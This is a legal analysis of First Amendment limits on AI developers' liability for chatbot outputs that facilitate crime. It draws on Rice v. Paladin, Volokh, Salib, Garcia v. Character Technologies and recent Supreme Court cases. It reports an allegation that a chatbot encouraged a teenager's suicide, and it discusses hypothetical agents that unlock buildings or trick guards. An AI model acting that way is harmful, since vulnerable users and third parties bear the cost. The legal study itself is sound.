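# Does the First Amendment limit AI developers' liability for outputs that help users commit crimes?

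## When does the First Amendment protect information that helps someone commit a crime?

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. If someone uses a chatbot's answer to commit a crime and the victims sue the chatbot's developer, the developer can argue that the answer was speech and that the First Amendment therefore stops a court from awarding damages for it. Judges and scholars who weigh that argument start from older law about books, lectures and articles that helped criminals. Two texts stand out: an appeals court's 1997 decision about a manual for contract killers, and a 2005 law-review article that accepts part of the court's reasoning and disputes much of the rest.

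### Damages, mental states and two exceptions

A damages suit between private parties might seem to lie outside the First Amendment, since no legislature has banned anything. The Supreme Court rejected that view in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a libel suit that an Alabama official brought against a newspaper. Such an official, the Court held, can win only by proving that the newspaper knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), explains why the form of the penalty matters so little. A speaker who stands to lose a house and a life's savings may keep quiet almost as readily as one who faces jail, and a plaintiff in a civil suit need not prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt. (Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, is a separate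 defence with separate rules.)

Sullivan depended on the defendant's mental state, meaning what the defendant intended or knew, and so does nearly everything below. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, ranks four mental states. A person acts with purpose when the result is their "conscious object", and with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow. A person acts with recklessness when they consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and with negligence when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

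Lawyers often use "intent" to mean either purpose or knowledge, which causes problems when the difference matters. Volokh illustrates the difference with the law of treason. If a father shelters his son, an enemy agent, knowing that this helps the enemy, he commits treason if he wants the enemy to win but not if he acts purely out of love.

The First Amendment generally protects speech that urges people to break the law. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Lawyers call speech that meets this test incitement. The usual justification for the imminence requirement is that when there is time to talk a listener out of a crime, the state should let other people make that argument rather than punish the speaker.

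Another exception covers speech integral to criminal conduct, meaning words that help carry out another crime or unlawful act. It goes back to Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co. (1949), in which a union of ice distributors picketed a company to force it into an illegal business arrangement. The Court upheld an order against the picketing and held that the Constitution does not protect words used as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". Without a rule like this, the state could hardly prosecute price-fixing, blackmail or conspiracy, which people commit mainly by talking and writing.

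Volokh thinks lower courts have applied the Giboney exception too broadly. In *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, a Volokh Conspiracy post introducing a later article, he recounts that the Supreme Court did not cite the case from 1991 to 2005, then revived it to justify bans on child pornography and on soliciting crimes. Lower courts have gone further, and some have treated speech as "integral to illegal conduct" merely because it violated the law under challenge. That reasoning would uphold any censorship statute. Volokh would read Giboney as a guide to making narrow exceptions, each of which must still protect speech that informs or persuades people who will not break the law.

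The Court also has not fully explained how its exceptions fit together. According to the American Constitution Society (2025), it has treated the sentence "I encourage you to obtain child pornography" as protected advocacy. Yet in United States v. Hansen (2023), it held that intentionally encouraging a specific unlawful act is unprotected solicitation. *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation* (2026) points out that the Court did not say why solicitation may be punished when the crime is not imminent, although Brandenburg requires imminence before other advocacy can be punished.

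Plain instructions are even harder to classify, because someone who writes a how-to text might not urge anyone to act and might never have met the criminal who uses it.

### Rice v. Paladin Enterprises

On March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Lawrence Horn, Mildred's former husband and Trevor's father, had hired Perry. Trevor was quadriplegic and had received a settlement of about $2 million for his injuries, which would go to Lawrence if Trevor and Mildred both died.

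A little over a year earlier, Perry had ordered *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* by mail from Paladin Enterprises, a small publisher that sold mainly through its own catalogue. The 130-page book gives instructions for finding work as a contract killer, committing the murder and escaping arrest. Perry followed many of them, from his first dealings with Horn to his efforts to avoid being caught.

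The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting, which means culpably helping another person commit a crime or tort. Paladin asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the single ground that the First Amendment was a complete defence. To isolate that question, it conceded, for purposes of the motion only, that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals and had in fact assisted Perry. It also conceded that it both knew and intended that criminals would use the book, as soon as they received it, to plan and carry out murder for hire. The relatives agreed in turn that Paladin also aimed its sales at crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who fantasise about crime, and that it had known nothing of Perry's particular plan.

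The trial court ruled for Paladin. The judge reasoned that under *Brandenburg* only incitement loses protection, and that *Hit Man* taught murder but did not incite it.

The federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states reversed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), Judge J. Michael Luttig wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel that detailed instruction in how to commit a crime is a form of help, and the law may treat it as such. Much precedent supported this. Another appeals court had refused in 1982 to give a publisher of drug-making instructions a First Amendment defence, and several more had upheld convictions of tax protesters who showed audiences how to file false returns, even though the protesters held sincere political views about the tax. Those cases were criminal prosecutions and *Rice* was a suit for damages, but Luttig assumed that speech the state may punish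 as a crime can also support a civil claim, at least where the state's interest in preventing the conduct is as strong as it is with murder.

Luttig's reading of Brandenburg depends on the word "abstract". The trial judge had read that case as protecting "mere teaching", but the Supreme Court had protected "mere abstract teaching" of the moral propriety or necessity of violence. That covers teaching someone that violence is justified, which is advocacy, but not teaching someone the techniques, which is preparation. Luttig conceded that the Brandenburg opinion is short and elliptical, but he argued that if its imminence test governed every crime committed with words, the Supreme Court would have overturned much of the criminal law in a few paragraphs without mentioning it. He added that Paladin would lose this motion even under Brandenburg, because it had conceded that it intended criminals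 to use the book "upon receipt".

The court then allowed for two qualifications. The less contentious is that a plaintiff who sues over abstract advocacy presumably has to meet the same Brandenburg test as a prosecutor.

The other concerns mental state, and it matters far more for later defendants. Maryland's civil law of aiding and abetting appeared to require only that the crime be a natural consequence of the defendant's act. Luttig thought that, to avoid chilling innocent and useful speech, the First Amendment may in some contexts bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge that the information one imparts could be misused". He had in mind publishers and broadcasters who address large, undifferentiated audiences and cannot tell which member will commit murder. He did not decide how far such a rule would go, because Paladin had conceded that it acted with the purpose of helping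 criminals, which was enough under any standard.

The sentence in Rice that defendants have most reason to quote was not necessary to the result, so a later court is free to disregard it. It is also hedged with "may" and "in some contexts". Luttig was firmer later in the opinion about manuals for activities that are or can be lawful, where he assumed that foreseeability or knowledge of misuse could not support liability. He left the plaintiffs' separate negligence claims to the trial court, so Rice does not settle whether publishers can be liable for negligence when someone is injured by following what they published.

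Would Paladin have escaped without its concessions? The court thought not. A jury could have inferred purpose from four kinds of evidence taken together, though perhaps not from any one alone:

- the book's declared aim, since it called itself an instruction book on murder;
- its sustained promotion of killing as a career, which a jury may consider as evidence of intent even if the First Amendment protects the promotion itself;
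- Paladin's marketing, including a catalogue entry whose "academic study only" disclaimer the judges took for sarcasm;
- the absence, as they saw it, of any genuine lawful use.

Paladin's marketing also strengthened the case against it. Readers had to send for a catalogue, choose the book from it and order by post, so a jury could find that Paladin had in effect sold the book only to murderers and would-be murderers. Legally, that would be little different from giving it to a particular person known to be interested in murder.

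Television networks and newspapers had sided with Paladin, warning that no film, song or news report would be safe. Luttig answered that those cases were different. A studio whose film inspires a copycat crime does not intend the crime, and an obvious artistic or informational purpose rules out inferring such intent. He assumed that news reporting, however explicit, could never support liability for aiding and abetting. Publishers of instructions for activities that are lawful, even if only in some circumstances, were unlikely to be held liable without strong independent proof of purpose. The decision did not bode well for manuals devoted exclusively to criminal violence, but he doubted that many defendants would again concede their intentions in "almost taunting defiance".

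No jury decided Rice. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* records that Paladin's insurer settled and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book. The same entry describes a later suit in Oregon by the victims of an attempted contract murder. Paladin did not make the concessions it had made in Rice, but the federal court still let the claims proceed because it found Paladin's intent clear enough from the book's content and marketing. That case also settled. The Oregon ruling is some evidence that Rice does not depend wholly on its strange stipulation, though both cases involved the same extreme book.

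### Volokh's objection: information with two uses

Rice binds only the federal courts in its region, and when Volokh surveyed the field in 2005, he found no Supreme Court decision that directly addressed the question. Justice John Paul Stevens had remarked in 2002 that the Court had not yet considered whether the First Amendment protects speech that teaches people how to commit crimes. The lower courts disagreed. Several appeals courts had denied protection to speech that intentionally facilitates crimes such as tax evasion and drug-making, and some had done so where the speaker merely knew of the criminal use. Two had instead applied Brandenburg, protecting even deliberate help with tax evasion or gang activity unless it incited imminent crime.

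Volokh thought courts erred by considering one lurid example at a time. He grouped the cases as "crime-facilitating speech", which he defined as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some listeners or readers to commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them. *Hit Man*, a murder manual, fits this definition. So do a chemistry textbook with a chapter on explosives, a researcher's account of a security flaw, a detective novel with an ingenious poisoning, and a news story that names a witness. A rule that covered *Hit Man* because its publisher knew of the danger would cover all of these too.

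He accepts that information that helps someone commit a crime is dangerous, and in one respect more dangerous than advocacy. A typical criminal needs the desire to commit the crime, the ability to do so, and either some confidence of getting away with it or indifference to the risk. Advocacy affects desire, usually slowly, and others can argue against it, whereas information provides ability immediately and counterarguments can't take it away. He therefore agrees with Rice that imminence is the wrong test. Instructions are useful to people who plan ahead, and a bomb recipe is at least as dangerous months before an attack as the day before.

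But most such information is dual-use, meaning that it has both lawful and criminal uses, and its distributor usually cannot tell which use a reader intends. The lawful uses are easy to underrate. A critic of a proposal to record the marks each gun leaves on its bullets is unlikely to persuade anyone that criminals can easily defeat the system if he may not explain how. A librarian who may not reveal a subpoena cannot publicly complain that it is abusive. Volokh argues that even *Hit Man* had innocent readers. Paladin sold about 13,000 copies in a country with roughly 20,000 homicides a year, very few of them contract killings, so most buyers were presumably curious or enjoyed imagining themselves as mercenaries. If he is right, the book had a genuine lawful use, contrary to the fourth kind of evidence in *Rice*. The sales figures support his account of who bought the book, but they don't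 show how much constitutional weight a vicarious thrill deserves, and he leaves that question open.

Volokh therefore concludes that First Amendment protection for speech to the public cannot depend on whether the speaker knows that some people will use it to commit crimes. A newspaper with a large readership must know that some readers will misuse a report about a website full of pirated films. A textbook publisher who doesn't know that bomb-makers use the book will know once the police say so. The law already treats some physical products this way. It is a crime to sell alcohol to a particular minor, but a brewer can legally supply distributors in a college town even when certain that some of the beer will reach minors.

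Volokh thinks a purpose standard works badly, though it looks like the natural alternative. The court in Rice found purpose sufficient, and the Justice Department favoured that standard.

Few speakers have the purpose of helping strangers commit crimes. Most want to make money, attract readers, or win an argument. He believes this was true of Paladin too. If its owners had answered sincerely, they would have said that they wanted sales and would rather no customer killed anyone, if only to avoid lawsuits. On this reading, Paladin's stipulation was a procedural device and probably false.

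Purpose is also hard to prove, so jurors have to guess, and people tend to guess badly about those whose politics they dislike. Volokh suspects that this is why jurors convicted Eugene Debs, the socialist leader imprisoned for an ambiguous speech against the draft during the First World War. A purpose test would also give people with radical opinions a reason not to voice them, since a writer's past statements are often the best evidence of the writer's aims.

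Whether the test protects speech also has little to do with harm. When a court suppresses a document, protesters often post copies online to defy the censorship. Those copies are as useful to a criminal as the original, but the protesters don't have the forbidden purpose. Copies of *Hit Man* spread online this way after the settlement, and a book that had been available only by mail order became free to anyone with a search engine.

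In his last example, by contrast, a retired burglar begs a friend to give up a planned break-in, then relents and explains how to disable the alarm. The burglar still hopes the break-in will never happen, so he lacks purpose. But his advice is just as useful to the friend, and it has no lawful value to weigh against the harm.

This leads Volokh to shift attention from the speaker's wishes to the likely use of the information. He would recognise an exception for speech that substantially facilitates crime when any one of three conditions holds:

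1. It is addressed to "a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it" for a crime or for evading punishment. Here knowledge is enough, as it is under the part of the federal bomb-making statute that covers teaching a person known to be planning a crime.
2. Even though broadly published, it "has virtually no noncriminal uses". His examples are social security numbers and computer passwords.
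3. It "facilitates extraordinarily serious harms, such as nuclear or biological attacks". He means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident, and he would allow restrictions at that level even on information with real scientific value.

He is confident only about the first. He offers the other two tentatively because he expects that their limits will be hard to define and fears that courts would widen them over time. Except where the harm would be catastrophic, he accepts that protecting dual-use speech under the First Amendment may slightly raise the risk of murder and lead to some deaths.

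Volokh's rule and the reasoning in Rice lead to different results in two kinds of case. *Hit Man* would probably keep its protection under Volokh's conditions, because Paladin sold it to thousands of strangers, most of whom had no crime in mind. Rice allows liability if a jury finds that the publisher wanted to help the killers among them. The retired burglar clearly loses protection under Volokh's first condition. Under Rice his position is uncertain, because the court never decided when knowledge without purpose is enough for liability, although its worry about large, undifferentiated audiences hardly applies to a man advising one friend.

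## Is an AI model's output protected speech, and whose right is it?

The judges in *Rice* never had to ask whose speech *Hit Man* was, because it had an author and a publisher who chose to sell it. With a chatbot, a company trains the model, a user types a question, and software composes a reply that nobody at the company has read. To raise the constitutional defence, a developer has to show that the reply counts as speech and that someone with First Amendment rights has an interest in it.

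### Three rights a developer could rely on

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) accept that a program has no constitutional rights, but identify three rights held by people that might protect its output: the developer's right to speak, the user's right to receive information, and the user's right to use a tool to create speech.

The developer's right is the least certain. A company chooses what to train a model on and uses human feedback to steer its answers, much as a newspaper publisher hires reporters and sets up procedures to get reliable stories. Volokh made a similar argument about search results in a 2012 paper that Google commissioned. But the company's employees don't write the model's answers and often couldn't have predicted them. The newspaper comparison may also be too broad, since a corporation's hiring and budgeting shape what it says too,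 and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects all of those decisions. The three writers call the question hard and leave it open because they think users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

One argument for protecting AI output relies mainly on the listener's right, the First Amendment interest of readers and users in receiving speech, whoever or whatever produced it. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The sender was a foreign government, so the Court relied on the recipients' rights. The Court has also protected advertising and corporate speech largely for the sake of the audience. Several lower courts have said that dead people have no constitutional rights, yet readers surely have a protected interest in Aristotle and Machiavelli.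 If protection depends on a text's value to its reader, nobody needs to find a human who meant what the chatbot said. A state that banned AI output criticising the government would harm readers in the same way as one that banned foreign pamphlets.

The right to use tools to create speech covers people who draft, edit or research with a chatbot. Volokh and colleagues compare it to the right to film the police, which several appeals courts have recognised. A person who is filming isn't yet saying anything, but can use the recording to speak later.

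### Salib's case for weaker protection

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's output. He contrasts AI developers with the designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state. The designer built the game to convey a message, whereas AI developers want a system that can output almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but it is unlikely that any engineer at OpenAI knows about them, let alone wants to tell people about them.

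Salib argues that training a model to be polite and to avoid dangerous subjects doesn't make its output the developer's speech, just as raising a child to be kind doesn't make the child's words the mother's. If the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother hasn't said it, and she may not even like Jennifer. The user isn't the speaker either. Someone who asks a friend for a haiku about pasta hasn't written the haiku, though they can make it their own speech by reciting it. Corporate ownership of the model doesn't make the output protected speech either, since a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

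Salib still allows users some protection. They have an interest in hearing speech, even from a speaker without rights, and in using tools that help them speak. But he thinks restrictions on either burden protected speech only indirectly. A law that directly restricts what protected speakers say because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law. Rules about tools for speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest, a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest, and other channels for communication. For restrictions that affect only listening, Salib thinks a "legitimate and bona fide" reason is enough.

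Salib takes that phrase from Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which American professors lost their challenge to the exclusion of a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak. The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that the case was really about immigration. Salib answers with Bridges v. Wixon (1945), in which a foreign union organiser already living in the United States defeated deportation because he had speech rights of his own. He also cites Pell v. Procunier (1974), in which journalists lost a challenge to a ban on interviewing prisoners of their choosing.

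*Bridges* is good evidence that a speaker's own rights make a difference, but weaker evidence of how listeners would fare in an ordinary case. *Kleindienst* concerned the border and *Pell* concerned prisons, and courts defer to officials in both places for reasons that have little to do with speech. *Lamont* involved ordinary mail, and the listeners won. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which is possible, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's rights. Salib is more persuasive on why developers aren't speaking than on why users' rights are so weak.

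Suppose a user asks a chatbot how lock picking works. The chatbot explains that spring-loaded pins keep the cylinder from turning and that a picker lifts them one at a time while applying slight pressure. A burglar reads this and breaks into a house, and the owner sues the developer.

Volokh and colleagues would give a chatbot's general explanation of how to pick a lock the same protection as one in a library book. A hobbyist, an apprentice locksmith or a tenant deciding whether to buy a better lock can learn the same thing from either, and a novelist can use it in a burglary scene. Salib would fully protect the book but give the chatbot's answer only the protection its listeners can claim. Under his view, a court could probably allow a burglary victim to sue the developer, because preventing burglary and compensating its victims are legitimate aims. But he might hesitate to impose liability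 for such a general explanation, since he advises regulators not to forbid chemistry as a subject and to target outputs that go beyond education and materially help someone make an especially dangerous compound.

Salib can reply that the owner's lawsuit doesn't remove the book from the library, so the information remains available. That is true of information about locks, but the library copy becomes less reassuring as people get more of their information from chatbots. This is one reason Volokh and his co-authors want to protect chatbots' output.

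### Doubts at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. It came closest in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social-media platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority said that a platform that compiles other people's posts into a feed can be engaging in its own expression. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts.

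Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. She was less sure about a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful content. She asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a particular view if a language model decides what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, noted that even the builders of such systems may not understand the systems' decisions, and asked, "Are such decisions equally expressive as the decisions made by humans?"

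Neither justice answered the question. Barrett's doubts matter more to future litigants because, as EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* points out, the majority needed her vote. But both justices were discussing software that sorts other people's posts. They were considering whether the platform speaks, and had no reason to consider what a reader gains from an answer written by software.

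### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Less than a year later, a federal judge in Florida applied Barrett's question to a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google and the company's founders. The suit didn't concern a crime by a user, but the defendants raised the same First Amendment defence that a developer would raise in such a case.

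The defendants filed a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a suit at the start because it would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore assumed in her *Order* (2025) that Garcia's allegations were correct. According to those allegations, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He had romantic and sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later and asked one of the characters what she would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

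Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive output. Litigants normally can't assert other people's rights, but the Supreme Court had let a beer seller do so in challenging a law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying beer. In a footnote, Conway added that the chatbot had no rights of its own, citing a 1983 decision about a talking cat.

Not every court is so willing to recognise a listener's right, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog.

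The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that the company had to explain how they were alike, and that it had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (LLM stands for large language model). In her view, speech has to be expressive, and the output looked more like the work of Barrett's unsupervised AI tool than like a human choice. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she didn't rule that it wasn't, so the company could have tried again with a fuller record.

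FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the judge's "cursory" analysis broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The criticism has force because she had just accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. Whether a human made an expressive choice matters when a company claims its own right to speak, but it is much less obvious why it should matter when the right belongs to a reader. Even Salib, who denies that developers speak through their models, would treat people as having some right to hear the output.

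Garcia thought the free-speech defence was wrong in principle. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that an adult who sent her son the same sexual messages as the chatbot did would be in prison. She asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence to exploiting children through AI. Her comparison is strong, but it doesn't require denying that chatbots produce speech, since the adult would go to prison even though those messages were also made of words.

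Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because Garcia had brought product-liability claims. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, though they may treat the thing that delivers them as one. In an earlier Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver could sue over the design of an app that allegedly distracted the driver. Conway allowed Garcia's claims on the same basis, to the extent that they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, which Garcia had agreed to drop.

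Her distinction is easier to apply to some of these features than to others. An age check is separate from what a character says, but the human mannerisms included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are part of the output itself.

The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Output that acts

Models also write programs, and AI agents carry out tasks on other people's computers. Salib discusses law professor Tim Wu's 2013 argument that the creators of search engines mostly want them to do something rather than say something. Wu warned that unless courts limit what counts as speech, every machine will qualify as its designer's speech.

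Suppose a user asks a model for a program that opens the electronic doors of a particular building. People can read the code and learn from it, so it has some claim to protection. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the code did when run. Courts would probably treat working malware the same way, while an essay on how such malware works would have a much stronger claim to protection.

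If an AI agent opens the doors itself, nobody receives information or writes anything, so neither of the user's rights helps much. The developer could argue that the agent's commands are text, but so are the commands a burglar types into a keypad, and that doesn't make them protected speech. An agent that emails a guard to trick them into revealing a password does communicate with someone, but that would hardly help the developer, since the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

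### What turns on the answer

If a chatbot's output isn't speech, ordinary tort law governs. The plaintiff can win by proving negligence or, in a strict product-liability claim, by proving that a defect caused the harm, regardless of what the developer knew.

If the output is speech, the exceptions for human speech still apply. The First Amendment would not protect a developer that set out to help murderers, just as it did not protect the publisher in Rice. Even without a First Amendment defense, aiding and abetting is hard to prove, because under the law Conway applied, the defendant must actually know of the wrongdoing and give substantial help. She let the aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers of the underlying model.

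Whether an AI model's output is protected speech matters most for negligence and design-defect claims, the latter of which allege that harm came from the way a product was built. These are the natural claims to bring against a company that was careless but did not intend anyone to commit a crime. Character Technologies argued in its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, that courts have "consistently" used the First Amendment to dismiss such claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to commit homicide. Many of these claims would survive under Salib's approach, and he suggests that the law could impose liability for each mildly dangerous output.

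Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas lets plaintiffs avoid the question of whether output is protected speech, but only if they can describe the defect without relying on what the chatbot said. The burgled homeowner would struggle to do that. The lack of a refusal system is a design choice, but the homeowner would still be complaining that the chatbot explained how to pick a lock.

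## What would a developer have to know or intend to be liable?

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) use a variation on *Rice v. Paladin* to test whether a developer would be liable if someone asked a chatbot for a technical manual on becoming a hit man, followed the steps and killed a person. They think courts will probably treat the chatbot's output as speech, and they expect the developer to win in all but the most extreme cases.

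A human author of such a manual could be liable, but Paladin, the publisher, had conceded that it meant to help murderers. A chatbot developer would not concede that. A court couldn't rely on the model's intent instead because, as the three writers put it, AI doesn't "intend" anything. The victim's family would have to prove that people at the company had the required knowledge or purpose, even though those people have probably never seen the conversation.

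### The Paladin-Taamneh standard

Henderson and his co-authors expect courts to apply a test they call the "Paladin-Taamneh standard". The second name refers to *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that imposes liability for aiding and abetting international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended its content.

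The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It accepted that they knew they played some role in ISIS's enterprise. But aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a particular wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS much as they treated everyone else. The family had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends. Without the requirement of culpable participation, the Court reasoned, any communications provider would be liable merely for knowing about wrongdoing and failing to stop it.

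The defendant in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) sold more than 450 noncitizens a worthless "adult adoption" route to citizenship and advised at least one of them to stay in the country unlawfully. He was charged under a law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration, and argued that the law punished a great deal of protected speech. The Supreme Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts that the defendant knows are illegal. Henderson and colleagues infer that if a chatbot wrongly told an immigrant to overstay a visa, its developer would not be liable unless it had set out to mislead immigrants.

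They conclude from these cases that negligence is not enough for aiding and abetting. Even general knowledge that a model's advice helps people commit crimes is "probably not enough".

That is a reasonable prediction, but the standard combines two cases about what the Constitution allows, *Rice* and *Hansen*, with one that interpreted a statute, *Taamneh*. *Hansen* shows that a law limited to purpose is valid, but it doesn't establish that every law needs that limit. The same month, the Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* that recklessness is enough to punish threats. A state can also define aiding and abetting more loosely than the Court did in *Taamneh*, as Maryland's law apparently did in *Rice*. Under such a law, the developer would have to rely on the First Amendment, and neither *Taamneh* nor *Hansen* settles how much knowledge the First Amendment requires.

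A chatbot also does more than the platforms in *Taamneh*, which carried other people's posts, because it composes an answer for the person who asked. The Court said that a weaker showing of knowledge requires a stronger showing of assistance, and vice versa. A plaintiff could argue that step-by-step instructions are such direct help that less knowledge should suffice. But the plaintiff would still have to show some knowledge, and in the hit-man example nobody at the company knew anything about the killer.

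Henderson and colleagues see a few ways for a plaintiff to win. In one, a company tells the employees who rate its model's answers that the model must always be responsive and helpful, but doesn't mention criminal requests. The raters then reward good answers to would-be murderers, knowingly making the model better at helping them. Henderson and colleagues call this an egregious lapse that a plaintiff could probably prove, though they expect it to be rare. The company would reply that an instruction to help everyone shows the same indifference for which the platforms in *Taamneh* were not held liable. The claim would be stronger if a manager had seen high scores for murder instructions and left them in place.

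Someone outside the company might also fine-tune a model for crime by training it further on examples chosen for that purpose. A YouTuber has already done something similar, training a model on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and setting it to post there. If a model is fine-tuned for crime, the natural defendant is the person who adapted it.

The last possibility is wilful blindness, which courts can treat as equivalent to knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so recklessness is not enough. The doctrine might help a plaintiff if a company already knows of specific incidents connected with the crime, but not if it is only vaguely aware that some users are dangerous.

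### Gun makers and internet providers

The Supreme Court has returned to secondary liability twice since Henderson and his co-authors wrote. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Mexican government accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting rather than negligence, and the Court unanimously ruled against it.

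Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), contrasts the gun makers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, gave him special discounts, and used high-pressure sales methods after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. Mexico couldn't name a rogue dealer, let alone a particular sale that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers' failure to make serial numbers harder to remove didn't count as assistance either. Kagan applied the principles of *Taamneh* without changing them, and by her reasoning a developer's failure to build a better filter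 would rarely amount to aiding and abetting on its own.

Cox v. Sony (2026) changed when an internet provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement by its customers. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that its service was "tailored" to infringement.

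The law professor Tyler Ochoa points out that lower courts had for over 50 years also accepted knowledge plus a material contribution as grounds for liability. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), he objects that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder has no further involvement with the buyer, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn that a particular one is breaking the law.

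Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a defendant knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. She still sided with Cox because the notices it received identified an internet connection, not a person. The infringer might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

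*Cox* narrowed liability for copyright infringement. It doesn't control a wrongful-death suit under state law, though developers will surely cite it, as Ochoa expects trademark defendants to do. Like *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, it concerns what a particular body of law requires, which courts decide before they consider the First Amendment.

### The reward for not looking

Henderson and colleagues worry that if liability depends on what developers know, developers will avoid finding out what their models output and why. When reviewers retrain a model to stop it from giving a dangerous answer, their corrections are evidence that the developer knew the model could give that answer, and a developer that never checked would have no such record.

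This danger seems greater for monitoring users than for testing models. A test report showing that a model will explain how to kill someone proves only general knowledge, which the three writers think is probably insufficient. Such a report could still hurt a developer in court, since allegations about Google's own research helped keep a claim alive in the Character Technologies case. But an employee who reads a customer's plan for a murder gains much more specific knowledge. A company that cared only about avoiding aiding-and-abetting claims would therefore have more reason to stop reading conversations than to stop testing.

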